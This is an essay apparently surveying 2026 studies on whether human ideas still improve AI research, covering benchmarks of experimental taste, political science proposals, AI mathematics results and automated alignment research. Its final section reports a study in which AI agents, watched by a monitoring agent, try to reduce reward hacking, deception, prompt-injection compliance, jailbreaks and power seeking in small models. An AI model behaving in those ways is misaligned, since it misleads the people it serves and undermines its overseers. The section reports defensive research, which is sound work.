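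Comparing a model directly with the experts doesn't work well if the model is much weaker or stronger than they are. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with GPT-4, the experts or Opus 5.0, whichever is closest to it in release date, and convert the result into a multiple of the experts' performance. For the newest models, this multiple depends partly on an estimate of how Opus 5.0 compares with the experts.

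The performance multiplier ignores time and compares final results. A deliberately weak solution counts as 0 and the expert's final result as 1:

> performance multiplier = (model's final score − weak solution's score) ÷ (expert's final score − weak solution's score)

If a model matched the expert's final result after 20 hours and finished at 1.5, it would have a compute multiplier of 2 and a performance multiplier of 1.5.

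### Faster progress in speed than in final results

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, including these:

| | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
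| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 |

Of the models in the table, only Opus 5.5 has an interval entirely above 1. The intervals are wide because the benchmark has only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can be many times higher on one than on another. An unusual mix of tasks would shift all the models' scores similarly, so the trend over time is more certain than any one model's score.

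The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months until GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, and has doubled every 3.0 months (95 percent interval 1.7 to 5.0) since then. The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no statistically significant change of pace. If the three-month doubling also applies to much larger experiments, it would bring forward some forecasts of AI progress.

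Both trends can hold because extra computing time improves a result by less and less. Suppose the expert reaches 0.9 after 20 hours and 1 after 40. A model that finishes at 0.9 has a compute multiplier of 20/40 = 0.5. A better model that reaches 1 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.1 has a compute multiplier of 40/20 = 2. The second model's compute multiplier is four times as high, but its final result is only 22 percent better.

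The scores in the table fit this pattern. The performance multiplier rose by roughly 0.15 for each doubling of the compute multiplier, both from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and from GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5. That is a large proportional improvement on GPT-4's 0.22 but a small one for a model that already matches the expert.

Final results have recently improved faster in absolute terms, though the doubling time shows no clear change. The performance multiplier rose by 0.48 in the two and a half years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and by 0.44 in less than a year after that.

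Which multiplier matters more depends on what limits the research. A lab short of computing time gains a lot from a model that needs less than half as much. A lab that wants the best possible answer to one problem gains much less, since Opus 5.5's final results were only 14 percent better than the expert's. In that case, a good human suggestion could still make a noticeable difference.

### How the models and experts worked

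The best experts were more careful about chance than the models were. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts first repeated the same training to measure how much the score varied, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could mistake luck for progress. An agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study made a similar mistake when it settled on a method after one quick test.

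Experts also usually changed one thing at a time, and proposed an average of 49 experiments per run. Fable 5.1 proposed 24, often with several training runs in each, and seldom stopped one early when the idea looked bad. Newer models do keep improving their solutions for longer. After 30 hours, 43 percent of Fable 5.1's runs improved on their chosen solution, compared with 21 percent of GPT-5's.

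Thinking more between experiments helps. Opus 5.0 had a compute multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at the highest. When Jaffe and Sherburn made it think even more while experiments were running, it often wrote numerical predictions before seeing the results and set conditions for stopping an experiment. Its multiplier rose by an estimated 38 percent for 53 percent more money, although the gain could be due to chance.

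A model that can predict a result doesn't need to spend computing time on the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks. Guessing that each score will be the same as the last one gives a baseline error, and random variation in training sets the smallest error possible. The models have closed about half the gap between the two.

TasteVal contains little evidence about inventing new methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Most of the better submissions combined known methods, and a few changed part of one. None contained a part that was new to the literature, nor did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs.

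The experts' submissions were similar, with 72 percent combining known methods, 20 percent tuning a standard one and 8 percent changing part of one. Combining and adjusting known methods was evidently enough to do well in 40 hours on one chip, so the results don't show whether people or models would propose better hypotheses when known methods aren't enough.

### Quick feedback and a fixed problem

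TasteVal's tasks are unusually easy to check. Scoring typically takes less than ten minutes, and the visible score predicts the final score well. Biomedical research gives a model far fewer chances to learn from its mistakes.

To see how much the models relied on the visible score, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score and the scoring method on four tasks, so the Researcher had to find its own way to measure progress. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither fall is statistically significant with only four tasks. The experts had been able to see their scores, so the test doesn't show whether they would have coped better than the models with the scores hidden.

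TasteVal also gives the Researcher its problem and a definition of success. *IdeaTaste* tests some of what this leaves out by having agents choose what to read, which problem to pursue and which method to try. The agents could read only papers from before 2026. Their score was how closely their proposals matched human papers from 2026, as a percentage of how closely those papers matched each other. The agents scored about 26 percent for their choice of literature, but only 18 percent for their ideas.

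The IdeaTaste agents' proposals matched human papers far more often on the problem and the reason for studying it than on the approach and research plan. That seems at odds with TasteVal, where the best models were good at finding an approach. This may be because a TasteVal model gets feedback and can try an approach and drop it, while an IdeaTaste agent has to choose one without running anything. Some of the IdeaTaste models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, are also smaller and cheaper than the leading models.

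A low match with human papers doesn't prove the ideas are bad. But *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found that models also do worse than experienced researchers at a different task, judging which of two safety research proposals is better.

### Would a person's suggestions still help?

TasteVal compares people working without AI and models working without people. It does not test complementarity, because no model received an expert's suggestions.

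Jaffe and Sherburn's cost figures suggest that such a test would be worth running. A full expert run cost an average of $9,123, mostly for the expert's time, while a run with Opus 5.5 cost $282. For the price of one expert run, a lab could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times and keep the best result. But an hour of an expert's time cost $119, less than half the price of one model run. If an expert could make a useful suggestion in an hour, it wouldn't have to improve the result much to be worth the money.

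Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) compares the next steps that researchers and models chose in the same situations. Anthropic looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, gave models the work up to that point, and asked them to propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

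The judge preferred the suggestion of Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for Mythos Preview in April 2026. This is evidence that models are improving, but it doesn't mean that Mythos Preview had better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers could have done better. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

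These two figures give a rough idea of how a model would do overall. Suppose every decision belongs to one of the two groups, and Mythos Preview wins 64 percent of comparisons after a poor human choice and 20 percent after a strong one. It would then win more than half of all comparisons only if over two thirds of the researchers' choices were poor.

Both figures are less reliable because the judge had the results of the researcher's step, which had gone badly in one group and well in the other, but nobody carried out the models' suggestions.

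Even so, the results suggest that people and models don't always go wrong at the same moments. A researcher and a model working together could therefore do better than either alone, if they could tell whose suggestion to follow. In Anthropic's comparison, the judge knew how the session ended, but a team in the middle of a project would have to decide without that information.

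## Choosing which questions to ask: a test in political science

TasteVal measures experimental taste on problems that people have already chosen. Choosing the problem is harder to test, because no score shows afterwards whether a question was worth asking. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tried to test this with SnyderBench, which compares AI proposals with the published work of James Snyder, a leading political economist who studies American politics. Snyder was one of Hall's advisers and has often written papers with him.

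### How SnyderBench works

Hall and Myers used 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2. They asked each model for 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics, and got more than 260 usable ones. Each proposal had to pair an important question with a research design, meaning a way of using data to answer it. Hall and Myers gave the models summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good work.

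Graders then compared pairs of proposals without knowing who or what had written them. In each pair, one proposal came from a model and the other was a condensed version of a highly cited Snyder paper. Some graders were AI models, and the others were PhD candidates in American politics whom Hall and Myers picked because they didn't know Snyder's work well.

For each pair, the graders judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly and which proposal would contribute more. Contributing more meant teaching us more about an important question or mechanism in American politics, if nobody yet knew the answers. A proposal can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, if a county assigned the colour of its ballot papers by lot, a study of whether the colour affected turnout would have an excellent design but would teach us almost nothing about politics.

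### Better designs, less valuable questions

GPT-4's designs won only 9 percent of their comparisons. Early models usually proposed comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't. These states tend to differ in other ways too, so comparing them can't isolate the policy's effect.

Models kept losing on design for nearly two years, but from January 2026 almost all new frontier models from both companies won more than half of their comparisons. These models looked for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule divides people or places into groups, much as an experimenter would. One example is an election close enough for luck to decide the winner.

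The comparison of designs somewhat favors the models. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and the models could learn from methods that researchers have developed since. Snyder also had to find the data and finish each study, whereas the graders judged the models' designs only as proposals.

The graders mostly rated the models' questions lower than Snyder's on contribution, including those from the newest models. This comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because Snyder's highly cited papers are the best of a long career, while each model made 15 attempts and nobody picked out the best ones. A highly cited paper can also make its question a standard one in the field. The graders had trained in that field, so they may have found Snyder's questions important partly because his work had influenced what they learned.

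### When graders disagree about value

The human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were more valuable. If two competent graders pick different winners from the same pair, the result depends on who graded it, and another panel might reverse it.

Disagreement also hides real differences in quality. Suppose each grader picks the better question 60 percent of the time, and the graders make their mistakes independently. Two graders will then agree on this share of pairs:

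> 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent

A model would win only 60 percent of its comparisons if all its questions were better than Snyder's, and would still win 40 percent if they were all worse.

But random disagreement doesn't explain why the models lost, since random grading would have given them about half the wins. The graders may have shared a preference for Snyder's questions on average while disagreeing about particular pairs, or the AI graders may have been more consistent than the people. Even a shared preference wouldn't prove that Snyder's questions were better, because the scientists Bao and colleagues surveyed consistently preferred hypotheses that resembled their own.

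Hall and Myers consider two explanations for the result. The models may not yet have learned what makes political science important, or the quality of a question may not be a meaningful concept in this field, in which case AI would have no standard to meet. They suggest a good question could be a "relational good", a term they take from Alex Imas for something we value because a person made it. The blind grading counts against this explanation of SnyderBench's results, because graders can't favor a question for having a human author unless they can guess who wrote it.

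Some disagreement comes from carelessness, and discussion can reduce it. Baig and colleagues had AI safety researchers compare AI-written proposals, and estimated agreement was 53 percent at first. After the researchers talked in pairs, it rose to 68 percent, counting only judgments they felt strongly confident about. Some had misread a proposal. On 92 pairs of proposals with a clear difference in scores, agreement was 77 percent, and the best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time. Similar discussions might make SnyderBench's results clearer, at least for pairs where one question is much better than the other.

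### Comparing AI's ideas with what people did next

*IdeaTaste* instead evaluates proposals against the papers that researchers went on to publish in 2026. It covers more than 90,000 proposals from six models in four areas of AI research, including code generation and automated research.

A language model summarised each idea under five headings: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Another model judged whether a proposal agreed with a human paper under each heading, and rarer kinds of agreement counted for more. Human papers compared with each other scored only 10.5 to 13.9 percent, depending on the area. AI proposals compared with human papers averaged about 2 percent.

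A low score shows that AI's ideas differ from people's, but not that they are worse. In Vienna in 1846, a benchmark that compared new proposals with what doctors went on to study would have scored another theory about the air high and hand-washing low.

In IdeaTaste's own results, the model that matched the most human ideas also received the lowest overall rating for its proposals. Reviewers gave that model, Llama 4 Scout from 2025, 22.5 out of 100, compared with 49.5 for the human papers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer human ideas and was rated 46.9. Reviewers rated its proposals higher than the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but thought them less feasible and less likely to succeed.

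IdeaTaste tested whether the AI proposals that matched no human paper were good ideas that people had overlooked. Eleven reviewers rated 192 documents, half AI proposals and half human papers, without knowing which were which. Overall, proposals with and without a match scored below the human papers by about the same margin. But on expected success, the gap was 15 points for proposals with a match and 26 for those without. IdeaTaste concludes that the unmatched proposals were weaker ideas rather than good ones that people had missed.

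That is weak evidence against the unmatched ideas. Expected success is only a forecast, and researchers usually publish an approach only after getting it to work, so the human papers had passed a test that the proposals had not.

The low match also bears on complementarity, because if AI had matched every human idea, people's ideas would have been redundant, however good they were. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) introduces a similar benchmark that covers 52 topics and treats matching purely as forecasting. An AI that forecast perfectly would propose what people were about to do anyway. IdeaTaste's models were far from that, so human researchers were still having ideas that these models missed. IdeaTaste didn't test whether adding those ideas would have improved the AI's research.

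### Do important questions have to come from people?

Some researchers think people will always have to choose the questions, however capable AI becomes. Tan (2025) argues in *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* that science has no value apart from what people care about. Bacteria don't try to understand evolution, and a question about it is important only because it matters to us. Research also uses limited time, money and attention, so somebody has to decide which questions deserve them. Tan regards these decisions as social and dependent on values, and adds that nobody can hold an AI accountable for them.

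Even if Tan is right, it doesn't follow that AI needs human hypotheses. In the future Tan proposes, AI generates hypotheses and people select and evaluate them. Supplying a preference is different from supplying a hypothesis. The women in Vienna wanted to survive childbirth, and their wish made Semmelweis's question important, but it gave him no clue that the cause was on the doctors' hands. In the test for complementarity, preferences determine what counts as value, so people could supply all the preferences while their hypotheses added no value.

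A research question usually contains more than a preference. Semmelweis wanted fewer mothers to die, but to ask why one division was deadlier than the one next door, he also had to know the death rates and see that comparing them was useful. An AI with the same goal and the hospital's records might have asked the same question. For the mathematical problems that AI has solved, by contrast, mathematicians supplied the complete question.

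### Can AI learn what people find important?

People may not have to keep supplying their preferences directly either. The Transmitter expects them to steer research only until AI knows better than they do which questions they want answered. One reason for doubt, given in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), is that choosing problems takes judgment that is hard to specify formally. But a model can learn a preference from examples without anyone writing down a rule for it.

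In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained small models on thousands of published studies in eight fields, including political science. The models saw only each study's question and theory and the standing of the journal that published it. They then sorted new studies into four journal tiers, a task where guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The accuracy of the best model in each field ranged from 55.0 percent in public administration to 85.5 percent in psychology.

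In management, Gong and colleagues also asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to place the studies. Their majority vote was right 41.6 percent of the time, not counting ties, compared with 59.2 percent for the best trained model. Leading general-purpose models without this training averaged 31.1 percent.

The editors and board members agreed on the exact tier barely more often than chance would predict, yet the models found a pattern in decades of journals' decisions. SnyderBench's graders may likewise have disagreed about individual questions even though their field has preferences that AI could learn. Their disagreement is therefore weak evidence that the field has no such preferences.

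Journal standing is an imperfect measure of importance because it also reflects fashion and reputation. It also changes over time. A model that Gong and colleagues trained on management papers from 2015 to 2020 was right about 46.7 percent of studies from after June 2025, compared with 58.3 percent for the same kind of model trained on more recent papers. An AI could keep up by reading new journals, but if AI came to write and review most papers, journals would increasingly reflect AI's choices instead of people's.

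Citations are another source of examples. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period to predict which paper had more citations. Training raised one model's accuracy from 69.7 to 82.7 percent, and that model did about as well on papers published after its training data ended. Tong and colleagues chose pairs with a large difference in citations, which makes the task easier than the one in TastyBench.

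Tong and colleagues then used the trained judge to teach a second model to propose ideas that the judge would score highly. This turns people's past preferences into new research ideas without asking anyone for a hypothesis. But it may push AI towards work that resembles what is already popular, and the judge would probably give a low score to an unusual question whose value nobody has yet recognised.

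### If AI knew our preferences perfectly

A stronger form of the argument from human values allows for all this. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) assume that AI outperforms people at the core tasks of science, and grant that it might even know human values perfectly. They still want people to decide which questions matter. They argue that people form their values partly by deliberating together, so these values aren't fixed facts for an AI to discover. They compare this to an election, where even an AI that could predict the winner with certainty couldn't replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from the citizens who deliberate and vote.

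This is a good argument about who should decide, but it doesn't show that research would go worse if people didn't make the decisions. An AI that correctly predicted a community's decision would investigate the same questions whether or not the community met to discuss them. The community would lose its say, but the AI's results could be just as good. Heidari and Mohseni also let AI generate hypotheses, including candidate treatments for disease. They ask that people set the standards for judging AI's proposals and keep real authority to reject them, which people can do without having better ideas.

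Deliberation could still give an AI information that it can't get elsewhere. People sometimes change their minds when they hear from the people a decision affects, and an AI trained on past choices might not foresee the change. Journals and citations mostly reflect what researchers value, and contain much less about what people with a rare disease want studied. The Transmitter suggests that understanding what patients and their families need most may always take a human touch. But an AI could ask patients for that information, and they could supply it without proposing any hypotheses.

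## Mathematics in 2026: human problems, AI ideas

In mathematics, AI has gone further towards supplying the decisive idea than in any other field. During 2026 it answered questions that mathematicians had worked on for decades, sometimes after little more than a request to try. But people had posed nearly all of those questions and invented the concepts needed to state them.

### Why mathematics came first

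A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A model can therefore try an approach, find the step that fails and try a different approach, without waiting for an experiment.

Finding an idea can also be far harder than checking it. The Jacobian conjecture was about when one polynomial function can undo another. In July, Levent Alpöge presented a three-dimensional counterexample that he said he had discovered using Claude Fable 5 (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, but that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find it.

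### OpenAI's October release

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, all from an unreleased model. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said almost all the results came from a single agent working from a single prompt. But a single prompt can contain a useful hint, and Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

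Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. The model made progress on about one problem in eleven. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each success cost about $1,100 to $11,000 in total, which is cheap for a problem that specialists had failed to solve.

One of the results is an example of AI supplying the idea. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The same question about fractions stayed open because nobody could find a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions. The model's 62-page proof works without such a definition.

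In early December, djbinder ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. AI solved some of the recent problems alone, and people solved others with a lot of help from AI.

djbinder found no evidence that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which might have made these successes less impressive, since a machine can search through many candidates. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share in OpenAI's release was similar, at 78 of 372, and most of the other results there needed a general argument.

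AI did much worse on the problems in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still open on a website devoted to Paul Erdős's questions, for their interest and difficulty. Five AI models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without human guidance and with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 percent), and the other four models solved none. AI had probably already solved many of the easier Erdős problems, and OpenAI's October model may also have been stronger than any of the five.

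*FrontierMath Erdős* would suit a test of whether human and AI ideas complement each other. Researchers could run the same models again with a mathematician's suggestion for each problem and see how many more they solved. The published successes can't show this, because they don't compare attempts at the same problem with and without human suggestions.

### Who contributed what to two algorithms

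In a 3-SAT problem, there are *n* variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find out whether any choice of values meets all the conditions. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was 27 years old, held that no method could do fundamentally better. For some fixed number *c* above zero, every algorithm would need at least this many steps in the worst case:

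> 2^(c × n)

In October, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that their models had refuted the hypothesis. In the algorithm Claude found, the exponent divided by *n* approaches zero as the problem gets larger, so the ratio eventually falls below any fixed *c*. The algorithm also counts how many choices of values work, which is a harder problem.

According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The paper's host website labels the text as mostly AI-generated and the level of human understanding as "some parts". AI models also wrote the Lean version, and other copies of the same models reviewed it and compared it with the printed proof, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written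 ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

People had supplied the question and a large body of earlier mathematics. The paper's 92 references range from satisfiability problems like 3-SAT to octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. If Anthropic's account is right, nobody gave Claude a hypothesis about how the algorithm might work. OpenAI's model independently reached a similar result at about the same time, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

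People contributed more to *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song. A minimum spanning tree connects every point in a network at the lowest total cost, such as by joining a group of towns with the least cable. The new algorithm makes no random choices, so it is deterministic, and it runs in linear time, so doubling the number of possible links about doubles the running time. Finding such an algorithm had been an open problem for decades.

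The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes the three researchers in a November blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", using GPT-6.2 Astra, and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. Their statement is fairly convincing because researchers usually gain by claiming more credit, whereas Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying its model needed no help.

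Sometimes the people involved can't say whether an idea came from a human or an AI. Epoch AI's *open problems*, a benchmark of unsolved problems, counts a problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas were unambiguously AI's. In one case, one author said it would probably be impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning, and another said that people had made some of the most important decisions. Epoch did not count that problem as solved by AI.

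The Riemann hypothesis is harder to judge. It states that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which determine how the prime numbers are spaced, all lie on one line. In the summer an Anthropic employee asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed but proved that at least 67.2 percent of the zeros satisfy the hypothesis, up from 41.6 percent. In November Alpöge settled the full hypothesis with internal Claude models. ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) describes this as a mathematician's result with help from AI.

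Adding a mathematician may have made the difference, but so may three months of improvements to Anthropic's models. To separate the two explanations, somebody would have to give the November models the same problem and the same computing time without Alpöge.

### Were the human conjectures useful?

AI spent much of 2026 testing human mathematicians' conjectures, which are a kind of hypothesis. The questions behind the conjectures were clearly useful, but the answers the mathematicians proposed may have contributed much less.

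AI refuted several of the best-known guesses, including Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, the Jacobian conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Many researchers also expected the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the work grows with the size of the matrices, to be 2. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a proof from the October release that it is at most 9/4, and in November OpenAI published an AI proof that it can't be lower.

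A correct guess about the answer to a yes-or-no question would at most halve the cost of solving it, because an AI without the guess can attempt both a proof and a refutation. Attempts cost $100 to $1,000 each, so the guess would save no more than that on each problem.

A suggestion about how to prove something could save much more, since there are far more than two approaches to choose from. Mathematicians' published work already supplies many of the methods. Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique of his, replacing a geometric object with one from another branch of mathematics, in two of OpenAI's solutions. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he calls the solutions "deeply creative" and says the two problems could hardly be further apart.

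Sauer's ideas helped the AI, but it evidently didn't need Sauer to suggest where to use them. If AI mostly recombines published techniques, mathematicians could still help by inventing new ones, though AI may be able to do that too. Another paper in the October release narrowed down where the zeros of the zeta function can lie. Leech and colleagues report that it proved a new sieve, a tool for studying primes, but the paper described its contribution more modestly, as making two existing methods compatible.

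### Concepts, selection and explanation

A new concept can matter more than the theorem it helps to prove. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis says that the real innovation in one of his preprints was the language that made its main theorem possible, especially two definitions. One definition later became crucial to another of his papers, and the language ended up in a 700-page book. A count of solved problems leaves out such work until somebody uses it to solve one.

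People also still choose most of the problems, but models can do some of the ranking. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) has language models compare pairs of problems and combines the results into a ranking by importance. OpenAI's release included apparent proofs for 90 of the 500. The ranking isn't an expert consensus, and the problems came from the existing literature, so the models were ranking questions that people had already thought worth writing down.

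Some AI proofs need explaining. In August Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which settled a famous question in geometry. The paper, written using Claude, was nearly 100 pages long, and the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine it was "so poorly written". After the 3-SAT result, by contrast, researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

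A simpler proof may help people find new uses for its ideas. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 results could do many new things with them, some practical. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to leave understanding and applying the ideas to AI too. An AI that can use the original proof may not need the simpler version.

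Willison (2026) quotes a June article in IEEE Spectrum about Tao's vision of "big mathematics", in which people do the creative parts of large projects and AI does most of the technical work. These roles were almost reversed in the spanning tree paper, where AI had the main ideas and the three researchers made them correct, simple and clear enough to publish.

### Conjectures and theories from AI

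Mathematicians were working on computer-generated conjectures long before language models existed. In the 1980s, Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti searched for relationships between the numerical properties of graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. One of its conjectures was that the average distance between points in a connected graph is never greater than the size of the largest set of points with no two joined directly. The mathematician Fan Chung published a proof in 1988.

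There is much less evidence about the models of 2026. The famous results all answer questions posed by humans, but djbinder's method could hardly have found any other kind, because a problem needs years of papers to become one of the 100 most discussed. So the lack of a celebrated AI conjecture this soon is only weak evidence that AI can't produce one.

AI has to propose intermediate claims whenever it writes a long proof. Some of those in the October release were substantial enough to fill their own papers. The proof about equations with solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the release, and four of the release's other papers cite the result about the zeros of the zeta function. This looks like the beginning of a theory, in which one AI result becomes a tool for others. But mathematicians would still have to find those tools useful for their own questions, and it is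 too early to know whether many will.

In June the AI researcher Sébastien Bubeck told The Washington Post (2026) that models don't have "broader agendas". A mathematician may solve a problem as one step in a years-long programme, while most of the October results began with a prompt about one problem. Giving an agent years of computing and a whole field to work on would be a better test of whether it could form an agenda.

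Good questions may become the main shortage in mathematics. At the pace djbinder measured, AI and people would resolve the remaining 68 of the 100 most-discussed problems in about 13 months, though these are probably harder than the 32 already resolved. Tao (2026) points out that anyone can generate endless open problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but few of them teach us anything when solved. If AI doesn't learn to pose fruitful problems, mathematicians' questions will become more valuable as it gets better at answering them.

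### What carries over to experimental science

The ability to connect distant fields should carry over well to other sciences, because it depends mainly on wide reading. Sauer's technique turned up in two unrelated problems, and Robin similarly proposed using a known class of drugs to treat a different eye disease. Fast checking carries over to research done entirely on a computer, such as algorithm design, but biologists still have to wait for cells to grow.

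A mathematical problem also usually comes with everything needed to understand it. The definition of 3-SAT, for example, fits in a few sentences. In experimental science, the necessary information may not be written down, as with Semmelweis's decisive clue, and some of it is hard to write down. Antonio Auffinger, a mathematician who has spent much of the past decade talking to biologists and other scientists, writes in *Open problems, open mathematics* (2026) that the intuition for setting up a new experiment "feels like witchcraft" to him.

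Experiments are also less conclusive than proofs. Suppose an AI generates 1,000 hypotheses, of which 90 are right. In mathematics, it can keep only true results by discarding every attempt that Lean rejects. In biology, a good test might pass 80 percent of the right hypotheses and, by chance, 5 percent of the wrong ones. About 72 right hypotheses and 46 wrong ones would then pass, so nearly four in ten of the apparent discoveries would be false. Someone who could spot implausible hypotheses in advance would save both the first round of tests on them and much of the work of repeating tests. That judgment is worth much less in mathematics, where a failed attempt may cost a few hundred dollars.

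## Alignment research: do human ideas still help the AI?

Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In August 2026, the field produced the most direct test so far of whether human ideas complement those of AI. Researchers gave some AI agents human-written ideas to start from, let other agents choose their own, and compared the results.

### The plan to automate alignment research

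AI companies increasingly use AI to build better AI. If that work speeds up while safety research still depends on people, safety may fall behind. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith argues that human researchers are too slow and too scarce to keep up, so AI should do much of the work. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on the problem at the time, compared this plan to recruiting more people, except that a lab can add automated researchers just by buying more chips (AXRP podcast, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023).

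Carlsmith's goal is an AI that does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Such an AI could do the research without people's ideas, though people might still check its work.

People are usually expected to supply the central ideas at first. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes an early stage in which people set the targets and research directions while AI agents run experiments. In a later stage, the agents invent new approaches and new measures of success, and people act more like a funding body that judges the results. If human directions no longer improved the agents' work, that would be one sign that the early stage was ending.

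### Ten failures with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested this at Anthropic. They built automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that propose and test methods for making models behave as intended. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
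|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group determine what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
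| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The last column shows how far the best method moved the model towards a perfect score:

> gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

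Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the gaps closed. A poor result on one benchmark lowers this mean more than it lowers an ordinary average. A method that closed 90, 90 and 10 percent of three gaps would have an ordinary average of 63 percent but a geometric mean of 43 percent.

In each run, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five automated researchers then worked on the same failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one proposed a method, wrote a short paper describing it, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. The agents could read and build on each other's results. They were not allowed to train on benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and a monitoring agent read their code before every test.

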